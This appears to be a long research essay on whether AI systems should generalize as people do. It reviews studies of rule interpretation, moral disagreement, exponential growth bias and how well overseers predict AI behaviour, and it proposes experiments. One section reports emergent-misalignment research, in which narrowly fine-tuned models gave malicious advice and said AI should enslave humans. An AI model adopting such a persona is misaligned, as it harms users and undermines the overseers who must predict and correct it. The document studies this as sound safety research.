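The clearest measurements of how people apply rules come from cases where a rule's text and purpose conflict. In *Understanding rule enforcement using drift diffusion models*, Engelmann, Hannikainen and colleagues (2024) told 119 participants about eight rules and asked whether various people had broken them. One rule comes from Mary, who wants to keep her house clean and announces that no one may wear shoes inside. The table uses her guests as labels, but its figures cover all eight rules.

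| What the guest does | Breaks the text | Defeats the purpose | Answers that he broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wears muddy sneakers and dirties the carpets | Yes | Yes | 95% |
| Wears new sneakers and the floor stays clean | Yes | No | 65% |
| Comes barefoot and stains the carpets with a bleeding toe | No | Yes | 26% |
| Comes barefoot and the carpet stays clean | No | No | 4% |

A system that always gave the majority's answer would match about 95 percent of answers in the clear cases, but only 65 percent for the new sneakers and 74 percent for the bleeding toe. (These ceilings may be a little low. If people read some rules more literally than others, a system that knew which ones could do better.)

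*Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of this kind in 15 countries. One of the survey's cases, described in Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* (2023), is a law against driving with any trace of alcohol on the breath, passed to prevent accidents. A driver who has used mouthwash breaks only the text, and one who has taken ecstasy defeats only the purpose. Overall, people relied more on the text than on the purpose, but the size of the difference varied markedly between countries because people's moral view of the act affected their reading of the rule more in some countries than in others.

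An experiment on 127 Irish law students helps to explain this. In *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*, Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues (2023) gave the same rules either decent or immoral purposes, such as a family forbidding contact with outsiders to avoid a dangerous virus or to protect its "racial purity". When someone's conduct defeated a decent purpose, students' agreement that the person had broken the rule rose by about 2 points on a 7-point scale, compared with only 0.35, which could be chance, when the purpose was immoral. If people count a purpose mainly when they approve of it, those who disagree about morality will also disagree about what an agreed text requires.

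The largest study of moral disagreement across countries is the Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018. Their website showed visitors a driverless car whose brakes had failed and asked whom it should spare. The site collected about 40 million decisions in ten languages from people in 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

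The researchers grouped 130 countries by their average preferences and found three clusters. The Western one includes North America and much of Europe. The Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists mainly of Latin America, along with France and some places with French influence. The Eastern cluster had a much weaker preference for the young, and the Southern cluster had a much weaker preference for people over pets.

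The clusters differ mostly in the strength of their preferences, so a system that followed the three main ones wouldn't go against the average view in any cluster. But the averages hide a lot of disagreement. Even on one of the strongest preferences, sparing the young over the old, about one choice in four went the other way. The visitors were also volunteers, many of them young, male and college-educated, so the study probably understates how much people differ.

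### Nearly everyone underestimates exponential growth

People can agree with one another and still be wrong. For example, they usually underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage. Psychologists call this error exponential growth bias, and Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the classic experiment demonstrating it in 1975. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that in one such study, 90 percent of participants gave less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

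Wagenaar and Sagaria described the answers with a simple formula. If a quantity grows by a factor of $e^b$ each year and was last seen at $y$, its value $k$ years later will be $y\,e^{bk}$. People answered as though it would be

$$y\,(\alpha e^{\beta b})^k,$$

where $\alpha$ was usually 1 or slightly more. For most people, $\beta$ was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph, i.e. they took account of a fifth of the growth rate or less.

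Timmers and Wagenaar give the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 for the years 1971 to 1975. These are powers of $e$, so $b = 1$ and the best prediction for 1980 is 22,026. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the formula gives about 400, and with $\alpha = 1.1$ it gives about 650. Adding the last yearly increase, 93, for each of the next five years gives 613. People therefore answered roughly as if growth had stopped accelerating in 1975.

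Some people guess even lower for compound growth than simple addition would give. A 2009 study by Christandl and Fetchenhauer asked people how much an economy would grow in 25 years at 5 percent a year (Mother Jones, 2009). The answer is 238.64 percent. According to a passage quoted by Econlib (2009), about 90 percent of participants guessed too low, and only 10 to 15 percent came between half and twice the true value. Adding 5 percent 25 times gives 125 percent, just over half the true value, so roughly three quarters of participants guessed less than that.

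People also make this error when the subject matters to them. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports a March 2020 survey that asked Americans how many coronavirus cases there had been on each of the past five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth by 45.7 percent. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did, so even this widely shared error varies between groups.

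Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, says the 1975 experiment was flawed and that other scientists have cited it too readily. His title suggests that the experiment's conclusion was still right, and the later studies support that conclusion with different questions and different people.

A better defence of human judgment is that real growth seldom stays exponential. Epidemics run out of people to infect, so someone who expects a rising curve to level off will often be right. That may explain some cautious forecasts, but it can't explain the answers to the economy question, which fixed the growth rate for all 25 years, or the coronavirus guesses, which were about days that had already passed.

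### A different wording gives a different answer

*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978) reports that showing people more of the series doesn't improve their extrapolations. Inverting the series does help, so that people look at the shrinking time between crimes, for example, instead of a rising crime rate. With shrinking series, the median student's $\beta$ rose to between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter of students were about right. The gain was smaller for graphs.

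Wording also affects how people estimate exponential growth. One question in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* describes a country with 974 infections, where the number either "grows by 9% per day" or "doubles every 8 days". The two rates are almost identical, and both give about 13,000 infections after 30 days. But Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, cite research showing that people underestimate exponential growth significantly less when a question gives the doubling time instead of the growth rate.

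Lammers and colleagues told all participants that cases were doubling every three days, then asked for the number 15 days ahead. People who first estimated the number at four intermediate points gave final answers 173 percent higher than people who answered at once.

Changing a graph's scale can fix one error and cause another. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues showed 95 Lithuanian students graphs of case counts for three countries. Some saw an ordinary scale and others a logarithmic one, on which equal steps mean equal multiples and exponential growth looks like a straight line. The students had to predict which of two countries' paths the third would follow, and 96 percent were right with the logarithmic scale, against 60 percent with the ordinary one. But only 42 percent could correctly read a value off the graph with the logarithmic scale, against 86 percent with the ordinary one. A short lesson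 reduced the difficulties with both scales.

So people can do much better, which is good news for schools and health agencies. But their answers depend on how a question is asked, so a developer who wants an AI system to generalize as people do faces an awkward choice about which answer to treat as the human one.

### Moral theories at the extremes

Moral questions have no true answer like 13,000 to check against. The blogger Scott Alexander (2018) argues in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* that they may not even have a settled human answer in extreme enough cases.

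He starts from a fact about correlated measures. Take five people with these scores for strength (invented for the example):

| | Ann | Bo | Cy | Di | Ed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grip | 20 | 35 | 50 | 62 | 65 |
| Arm | 22 | 33 | 51 | 66 | 61 |

The correlation is about 0.99, and the two measures rank nine of the ten pairs the same way. They differ only on Di and Ed, so the word "stronger" works well for every other pair but doesn't settle who is strongest. Disagreement about who comes first is normal in bigger groups. With bell-shaped scores and a correlation of 0.9, the person with the best grip out of 1,000 is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above average in grip but only 2.9 in arm strength, and someone else usually has a stronger arm.

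Alexander thinks happiness is like this. Scandinavians rank highest when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, and Latin Americans rank highest when people report how much positive emotion they feel. Two people could learn the word "happiness" from the same examples, such as a contented millionaire and a prisoner in chronic pain, and agree for years that Costa Rica is happier than North Korea. They would discover they meant different things only when they compared Costa Rica with Finland.

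He then applies this to morality. Utilitarian, religious and rule-based theories all condemn stealing from the poor and praise giving to charity, because people judged each theory by how well it fitted such cases. Taken to the extreme, one theory would have us fill the universe with drugged, blissful rats and another with choirs singing praise. Alexander admits that his strength example understates this disagreement. The person with the strongest grip still has very strong arms, whereas a universe of blissful rats is an abomination on the religious view. He prefers to compare the theories to train lines that share a track through the city and then split toward opposite ends of the region.

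Alexander offers analogies, not data, and few people follow any theory to its limit. His most interesting observation is that someone whose sense of right and wrong developed in ordinary cases, where moral theories agree, may find every theory's extreme conclusions repugnant. Then there is no verdict of hers to copy. But he seems too optimistic about agreement in ordinary life, since people split 65 to 35 over the new sneakers in Mary's hallway, which are not an extreme case.

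### Considered judgments instead of first answers

One reply is that nobody proposed copying snap judgments. Carlsmith, for example, wants systems to reach conclusions that people would endorse on reflection. Flanagan and colleagues tested the effect of brief reflection, using eight rules much like Mary's. Some people had to answer within 4 seconds, while others had to wait at least 15 seconds and explain their answer in writing. The table shows the share who said that someone had broken the rule.

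| Case | Within 4 seconds | After a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks text and purpose | 94% | 96% |
| Breaks text only | 52% | 67% |
| Defeats purpose only | 43% | 26% |
| Neither | 7% | 6% |

In the two hard cases, the majority grew from 52 to 67 percent and from 57 to 74 percent. Reflection therefore increased agreement, though a quarter to a third of people still disagreed with the majority.

Reflection also moved people toward the text of the rule. This is a little surprising, because resource-rational contractualism predicts that people who think harder will look past a rule to what everyone would agree to. The finding and the prediction can be reconciled, because Flanagan and colleagues asked whether someone had broken the rule, not whether he had done wrong. So a developer who wants to collect people's considered judgments first has to decide which question to ask them.

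People who reflect long enough on a question about exponential growth end up calculating the answer. Anyone who correctly compounds 5 percent annual growth over 25 years gets a total increase of 238.64 percent, and a system can reach that answer by arithmetic without copying a human pattern. Ethics has no comparable calculation. One commenter on Alexander's post points out that somebody might reflect carefully on an extreme case and still have no idea what her judgment is.

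Copying people's considered judgments also weakens the argument from predictability. An overseer who guesses what a system will do from her own first reaction will be wrong wherever reflection would have changed her mind.

### One named group

A developer could instead match the people who will oversee the system. They are a definite target, and a specific group can be more uniform than the public. Hannikainen and colleagues found that legal experts kept closer to a rule's text than laypeople did and were better at setting aside their moral view of the act. In a two-player game, people also relied more on the text when they had an incentive to give matching answers without communicating. Overseers who wanted to agree with one another could likewise rely on the text.

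Overseers may have another reason to want an AI system to follow the text of a rule. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which flexible rules permit justified exceptions but also let cheaters hide behind excuses, so rigid rules protect cooperation better when nobody can see other people's motives. Overseers can't easily see an AI system's motives either. They might sensibly want it to obey the text even where they would forgive a colleague for using her judgment, but then they would not be asking it to generalize as they do.

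Choosing experts doesn't reliably remove shared errors. In the 2009 study, experts underestimated growth less than other people did. But *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* notes that even people with advanced training in mathematics show the bias, and the Lithuanian computer science students did no better than the language students until they had the lesson.

Choosing which group to copy is also a moral decision. A system that allocates hospital beds affects patients as well as the doctors who oversee it, and a system that copied the doctors would also copy any beliefs they hold about which rules apply only to some people. Copying a specific group is easiest to defend when its members are the only people affected.

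### Only where people agree

The most cautious proposal is to have the system act by itself where people agree and ask or hold back where they don't. A commenter on Alexander's post suggests a formal version, in which the system scales several moral theories so that their scores for ordinary outcomes roughly match, then chooses the option whose worst score is highest. For example, two theories might both give ordinary life a score of 10, while each gives its own ideal universe 100 and the other's −80. The worst score is then 10 for ordinary life and −80 for either ideal universe, so the system leaves ordinary life alone. This protects against fanaticism, but someone still has to choose the theories, and including a single eccentric one could block almost any improvement.

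For rules, the proposal fits the evidence well. Agreement was around 95 percent in the clear cases, and a developer could often spot the unclear ones in advance by checking whether a rule's text and purpose support the same answer. Hesitation is another sign that a case is unclear. In Engelmann's experiment, the median response time was about 2.3 seconds in clear cases and 2.7 to 3.0 seconds when text and purpose conflicted.

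Errors that most people share are harder to catch. About 90 percent of people underestimated the growing economy, so a system that relied on agreement would confidently adopt their mistake. People's hesitation might not reveal the mistake either, because the people who most consistently assume straight-line growth are especially sure of their forecasts, according to research that Lammers and colleagues cite. People can also agree on a contradiction. In *Are There Cross-Cultural Legal Principles?*, researchers asked 3,054 people in 11 countries about, for example, laws that nobody can understand. Those asked whether there could be such laws tended to say no, while those asked whether there are any tended to say yes.

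Agreement among people is therefore a reasonable guide when no independent check exists, as with Mary's shoes, but it is a poor substitute for a check when there is one. The drawback is that the system gets the least guidance in unfamiliar cases, which are the reason people wanted it to generalize as they do.

### What a study would have to measure

None of these experiments had the same people extend trends, categories and rules, so nobody knows whether someone who reads rules literally also tends to continue straight lines. Most also tested each person in only one session, so when two people disagree about the sneakers, they may differ consistently, or their answers may vary from week to week.

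A study that could settle the matter would give the same people all three kinds of task and repeat them some weeks later. The cases would range from very familiar to very strange, and a separate group would rate how strange each one is. People would answer once quickly and once after discussion, and each question would appear in at least two equivalent wordings. Some participants should oversee AI systems for a living, and they should come from several countries. The researchers would score accuracy separately from agreement wherever a correct answer exists.

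Whether there is one human pattern depends on how often two people agree about the strangest cases, compared with how often one person repeats her own earlier answer. If people repeat themselves 85 percent of the time and match each other 80 percent, there is one human pattern, and the accuracy scores will show how much of it is worth copying. If they match each other 80 percent of the time only within a profession or a country, developers have to choose which group to copy. If people repeat themselves only 55 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, they have no stable judgment about those cases to copy.

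## Can overseers predict AI systems, and does human-likeness help?

A developer who has chosen a human pattern to copy would still need evidence that copying it helps overseers. According to the argument from predictability, people can predict what a human-like system will do. Researchers can test this by asking people to predict how AI systems will behave and counting how often the predictions are right.

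### The human generalization function

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) use the term "human generalization function" for how overseers and other people revise their beliefs about a system's performance on some tasks after seeing it succeed or fail at others. In symbols, $b(x \mid x', f)$ is the probability a person assigns to system $f$ answering question $x$ correctly after she has seen its answer to another question $x'$.

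To measure how people generalize from one of a language model's answers to another, Vafa and colleagues asked people how likely a model was to answer a certain question correctly. They then showed each person a model's answer to a different question and asked whether they wanted to revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, on subjects from sociology to logic puzzles. People didn't revise their estimates for most random pairs of questions, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's minds, and used it to choose most of the later pairs. They collected 18,972 judgments.

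People revised their beliefs in fairly predictable ways. Given one pair that had changed people's beliefs and one that hadn't, BERT correctly identified which was which 81 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a baseline that used only whether the model's answer was right. BERT also predicted that people would revise their beliefs more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

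Such regular habits can mislead an overseer about a more capable model. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, so it is at least as good as the first on every question. Suppose a user has 100 questions each in arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. She sees that the first model can only do arithmetic, so she gives it just those 100 questions, and all the answers are right. The second model's calculus impresses her, so she gives it all 300 questions, and 100 of the answers are wrong.

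They then estimated how well people's expectations matched eight real models. The score in the table is 1 if people are certain about every question and always right. The threshold is how confident a user must be before relying on the model, so a higher threshold gives more weight to questions the model gets wrong.

| Model | 50% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
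| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, came first at the low threshold and last at the high one. But the reversal is slight. At the high threshold of 99 percent, a model's score is close to one minus people's average confidence that it will correctly answer the questions it gets wrong. That confidence was a little over 60 percent for both Alpaca and GPT-4, and only a point or two higher for GPT-4. The scores also depend on BERT's estimates of people's beliefs for 500 sampled pairs of questions. The evidence is stronger that, after seeing one answer, people were too confident in all of these models on the questions they got wrong.

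### Predicting later models

Later studies mostly find the same kind of mistake. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) gave 300 people economic choices, such as how many of 200 tokens to bet on a coin flip that pays two and a half times the stake. The participants then predicted what an AI chatbot, GPT-4o, would choose on a user's behalf. In every problem, their average prediction was much closer to what people had chosen than to what GPT-4o chose. Each person's predictions also leaned toward their own choices. People who had used AI more did no better. Another 300 people, who predicted other participants' choices instead, were considerably more accurate.

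People also assume that what is hard for them is hard for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested ChatGPT 3.5 on 414 school mathematics problems. It got 82 percent right, compared with 67 percent for people, and its success on a problem was unrelated to how hard people found it. People still expected it to do worse on harder problems, and they lost more confidence in it after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

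This may matter less when people use a system for longer. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people make diagrams with an AI tool and inserted errors into its work. People used the tool less when they saw more errors, but errors on easy diagrams didn't reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones.

Subject matter is also an unreliable guide to what an AI system can do. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI system's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. According to *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025), a language model's accuracy can vary greatly between prediction tasks that use the same dataset, and expertise in a subject doesn't explain the differences. An overseer who tests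 a model on one medical question and then trusts it with another therefore takes a larger risk than she would with a doctor. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites a finding by Nicholas Carlini that people predicted GPT-4's performance only marginally better than chance.

Teaching people about a model's weaknesses helps somewhat. In Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues' *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), 20 people judged whether to rely on GPT-3.5 for each of 20 questions, learned descriptions of where it tends to fail, and judged the same questions again. Eighteen improved, and accuracy on questions about general facts rose from 13 to 87 percent. But accuracy on moral scenarios fell from 64 to 12 percent, apparently because people applied the descriptions to questions they didn't fit.

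The models in most of these experiments are far behind current ones, and many of their mistakes will have disappeared. No published study seems to measure how well people predict the strongest models of late 2026. But people's habits of guessing may outlast any one model's mistakes. He and colleagues point out that if different people each expect the same system to choose as they would, most of them must be wrong, however good the system is.

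### Do language models extend functions as people do?

People would predict models more accurately if models generalized as people do. Researchers can compare how the two generalize fairly precisely when the task is to learn a function. Akata and colleagues gave language models up to 49 pairs of numbers from a hidden function and asked for the next output. Qwen-3 models came close to a Gaussian process that knew which kernel had produced the function. Other families did worse. Only the largest Llama model occasionally beat simply repeating the output of the nearest known input.

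For functions of one input, the models' answers were most probable under very rough kernels, but part of that result is an artefact. When Akata and colleagues applied the same test to predictions from a Gaussian process with a smooth kernel, the test wrongly favoured a rough one.

For example, suppose that for some input a smooth kernel predicts 5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a rough kernel predicts 6 with a standard deviation of 1, and a model outputs 5.3. The output is closer to the smooth kernel's prediction, but it is about seven times as probable under the rough kernel, because it is three standard deviations from the smooth kernel's prediction and only 0.7 from the rough kernel's.

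Akata and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that models' predictions contain some random error. They estimated the size of this error from all the predictions together and added its variance to each kernel's variance. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.5 in the example, the answer of 5.3 becomes about twice as probable under the smooth kernel as under the rough one.

The preference for short length-scales survived the correction, and it means that the models treated a known output as informative only about nearby inputs. Even this is somewhat doubtful, because the noise in the examples was as large as the variation in the functions, and a model that followed the noise would also look as if it expected rapid changes. Akata and colleagues didn't give the same problems to people. With three or four inputs instead of one, the smoothest kernel fitted best even without the correction.

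Further training shifted the bias. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model on smooth functions in two ways. In supervised training, it learned to reproduce correct answers. In reinforcement learning, it got a higher reward the closer its own answers were to the correct ones. The table shows the average log-probability of its predictions under a smooth kernel, where numbers closer to zero mean a better fit.

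| Functions in the test | Before training | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | −6,390 | −3,830 | −3,990 |
| Jagged | −5,030 | −5,980 | −3,780 |

Both methods worked on functions like those in training. On jagged functions, which the model hadn't trained on, only reinforcement learning moved its answers toward the smooth kernel. Some of the improvement may just be the model's answers becoming less erratic, as Akata and colleagues think happened when they repeated the training with a Llama model. Still, modest training can apparently change how a model extends functions, so developers could try to make it extend them as people do.

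However, a model may not have one fixed way of generalizing that could be changed. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) gave models a few points from a function and kept the points the same while varying the prompt. The predictions moved toward the right kind of function when the prompt named it, and away from it when the prompt named the wrong kind. The answers also changed when the prompt listed the points in a different order or asked for all the outputs at once instead of one at a time. A Gaussian process with a fixed kernel would have made the same predictions whatever the order of the points. People are also sensitive to wording, as the experiments on exponential growth found, but they may not be sensitive to the same wordings as models. An overseer who has tested a model with one form of question therefore can't assume she knows how it will answer another.

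### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-known failure to predict how a model would generalize came from training on a narrow task. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without mentioning the flaws. When they asked it about unrelated subjects, it sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans. They named this "emergent misalignment". *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) notes that Betley's team discovered it by accident.

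Edward Turner and colleagues, who reproduced the effect with other kinds of harmful training data, report that experts surveyed before the results came out also found them highly unexpected. The survey measured surprise and didn't collect forecasts that could be scored, but it is almost the only measurement of what experts expected.

The result seems to contradict the size principle. Thousands of examples of bad code, with no other kind of bad behaviour among them, should favour the lesson "write bad code" over the much broader lesson "do harm". But people sometimes draw the broader lesson too. If they find out that a programmer has been secretly sabotaging his customers, they will probably trust him less with other things, because they have learned something about his character. Betley and colleagues suggested that the model had learned a malicious persona. If so, it generalized somewhat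 as people do about each other, and the experts were surprised because they were thinking of the training as a lesson about code.

More recent results complicate this explanation, because models also gave misaligned answers after training on a taste for strange art, which hardly suggests a malicious character. *Position* (2026), which argues that research on misalignment needs stronger evidence, describes training models on two sets of odd but harmless preferences, one aesthetic and the other scatological. On eight of the questions from the original research, 5.9 and 4.5 percent of their coherent answers, respectively, counted as misaligned. Other researchers had found about 4 percent after training a model on malicious code, though this is only a rough comparison.

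The effect also depends on details an overseer would be unlikely to think of. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few examples of good behaviour seemed to cure the misalignment almost at once, but that this apparent cure depended largely on a difference in response length. When the researchers removed that difference, the models could become misaligned again. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight kinds of behaviour separately and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed.

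Some researchers now try to predict these effects before training. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) has a language model rate a training dataset on features such as whether it teaches a coherent bad character or only isolated mistakes. The forecaster can make these ratings without imagining what a person would learn from the data. If the ratings prove accurate, overseers could predict how even a model that isn't human-like will generalize.

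### Tests of whether likeness helps

*On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) also makes the argument from predictability, and two experiments come close to testing it.

The first study, *Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023), used a video game in which a player lands a spaceship between two flags. The AI and human pilots succeeded equally often but flew differently. The AI tended to come down outside the flags and slide along the ground into the space between them, while people usually steadied the ship above the target before landing. After playing the game, 119 students watched between half and three quarters of each landing and guessed whether it would succeed.

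Students who didn't know which pilot was flying predicted the AI correctly about 58 percent of the time and the human about 66 percent. The label "AI" therefore can't explain the difference, which probably came from how the ship moved. The students thought they had predicted both pilots equally well. The difference in accuracy supports the argument from predictability, but it comes from only one game, and the study compared an AI with an actual human rather than with a more human-like AI.

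The second experiment is larger and compares algorithms with each other. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people a social media feed ranked by one of 25 algorithms. Participants had to work out what the algorithm was doing and, after practising with feedback, predict which of two new posts it would rank higher. The researchers classified each algorithm by three properties.

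1. It is "available" if it uses an idea that people would readily think of, such as how toxic a post is. Counting commas is not.
2. It is "compact" if people can hold what it does in mind as one idea. An algorithm that subtracts twenty times the retweets from the likes and divides by the views isn't.
3. It is "aligned" if it applies the idea as people would. Adding random noise to the number of likes breaks this.

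People predicted algorithms with all three properties correctly 85 percent of the time and the others 54 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. They predicted even the hardest algorithm with all three properties correctly 79.6 percent of the time, compared with 61.6 percent for the easiest of the others. An algorithm's inner workings mattered little. People did well with a complicated neural network that ranked posts by toxicity and badly with a program that only counted commas.

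All three properties concern how well an algorithm fits the way people think, so the result is good evidence that this kind of likeness helps. It also adds a condition to the argument from predictability. Even when a system applies a concept as its overseer would, she needs to know which concept it has learned. A person asked to rank posts by their commas would do exactly what the comma algorithm does, but people couldn't predict the algorithm because they never guessed that it used commas. In the terms of Bayes' rule, they gave that hypothesis too low a prior.

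The experiment provides less evidence about systems that differ only slightly from people. Five of the ten "unaligned" algorithms had random noise added, which makes any system harder to predict, human-like or not. A more worrying case is a system with a consistent concept that differs a little from the human one, like Carlsmith's "schmonesty". An overseer would see such a system behave as expected many times before it did something unexpected.

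Two other projects made AI systems more like people but didn't test whether overseers could predict them better. One is the Google DeepMind experiment with odd-one-out choices, which Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues published in 2025. Closer agreement with people should make the models easier to predict, but the tests measured only the models' choices.

The other project is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues published in 2025. They trained a language model on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. In nearly every experiment, it predicted the choices of people left out of its training better than specialized psychological models did. Critics doubt that it works the way people do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could repeat back far longer strings of digits than anyone can remember, so an overseer who concluded from its success in ordinary experiments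 that it shared people's limits would be wrong about its memory. Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu found that in some tasks it still predicted people's choices well after they removed the instructions, which suggests that it relied partly on patterns in the choices themselves.

### When a system is only partly like people

A system can also look more human-like than it is. Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 people repeatedly choose between a person and an AI system to solve easy and hard mathematics problems. People solved 78 percent of the easy problems and 23 percent of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66 percent of each, so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems. Half the participants saw an AI that had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, and the rest saw a neutral "black box".

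After 60 rounds, 34 percent of those with the chatbot chose the AI for both kinds of problem, compared with 15 percent of those with the black box, even though the system performed the same in both cases. People who thought of it as a kind of person apparently reasoned that anyone so good at the hard problems must be better at the easy ones. This is a reason not to make a system seem more human than it is, though it doesn't count against systems that really do generalize as people do.

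He and colleagues prove that real improvements can do harm for a similar reason. In their model, the loss from a choice is the square of its distance from the user's best choice. Suppose a user can take a safe default with an average loss of 1, and looking into the decision herself would mean a larger loss. An AI system's choice is 2.1 away from her best choice, so delegating to it gives a loss of 4.41. She overestimates how much the system is like her and thinks its choice is only half as far away, so she expects a loss of about 1.10 and sensibly takes the default.

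Now a developer improves the system so that it misses by 1.9. Delegating produces a loss of 3.61, which is still much worse than the default, but she expects a loss of about 0.90, so she delegates. She is worse off even though the system has become more like her. If she had correctly estimated how far it misses, she would have kept the default both times. This result is theoretical and the numbers are invented, but it depends only on people overestimating the likeness, which He and colleagues observed with GPT-4o.

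The evidence supports the argument from predictability when a system closely matches people and overseers know what it has learned. It doesn't support the argument for systems that match people in most cases but not all, which are the kind developers are likely to build.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have compared how well overseers predict AI systems that are equally accurate and equally regular but differ only in how closely they generalize as people do. Popowski and colleagues' procedure could be adapted fairly easily to test this.

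The overseers would see invented quantities on a scale from 0 to 10, with examples only up to 5. Half of the true relationships would continue past 5 as most people expect, and half would level off. Each overseer would work with one of three systems, which would look the same on the screen and give identical answers up to 5.

| System | What it does beyond 5 |
|---|---|
| Human-like | Continues each trend as the average person does |
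| Strange | Holds each quantity at its last known value |
| Partly human-like | Acts like the first system for 80 percent of quantities and like the second for the rest |

How the third system handles a quantity would depend on something nobody would look for, such as the number of letters in the quantity's name. All three systems would then be right about half the time beyond 5. The third system would also follow a rule as simple as the human-like system's, so any difference in how well people predicted the two would come from human-likeness, not from simplicity or noise.

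Starting with the sixth answer, the overseer would predict each answer before seeing it, say how confident she was, and decide whether to let the system act alone or pay to check it. She would get no feedback on the first 20 answers and full feedback on the next 60. The main outcome would be the number of missed surprises, meaning cases in which she let the system act alone and it did something she hadn't predicted. The researchers would also add up the cost of her checks and missed surprises. Some participants should be people who oversee AI systems for a living.

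Carlsmith's side of the dispute would expect overseers to learn the strange system's rule from feedback and then predict its behavior about as well as the human-like system's. If they did, human-likeness would be useful mainly where the first surprise could be disastrous, because overseers would have no chance to learn from it. If overseers still mispredicted the strange system after 60 rounds of feedback, the case for human-like generalization would be much stronger.

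A partly human-like system is the hardest to predict. Suppose its overseer sees it behave as expected four times out of five and stops checking. She will miss about 20 surprises in every 100 cases. An overseer who distrusts a stranger system and checks all 100 cases will miss none. If missing one surprise is worse than doing five checks, the overseer with the more human-like system does worse overall.

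The same design would work for rules. One system could follow a rule's purpose wherever most people do, as with the bleeding toe on Mary's carpet, and another could always follow the text. A second version of the experiment should replace the artificial systems with language models. Researchers would train one copy of a model on people's answers and another on answers that follow a different regular pattern. They would have to check how each copy behaves in new cases before asking anyone to predict it, because the training might not generalize as they expect.
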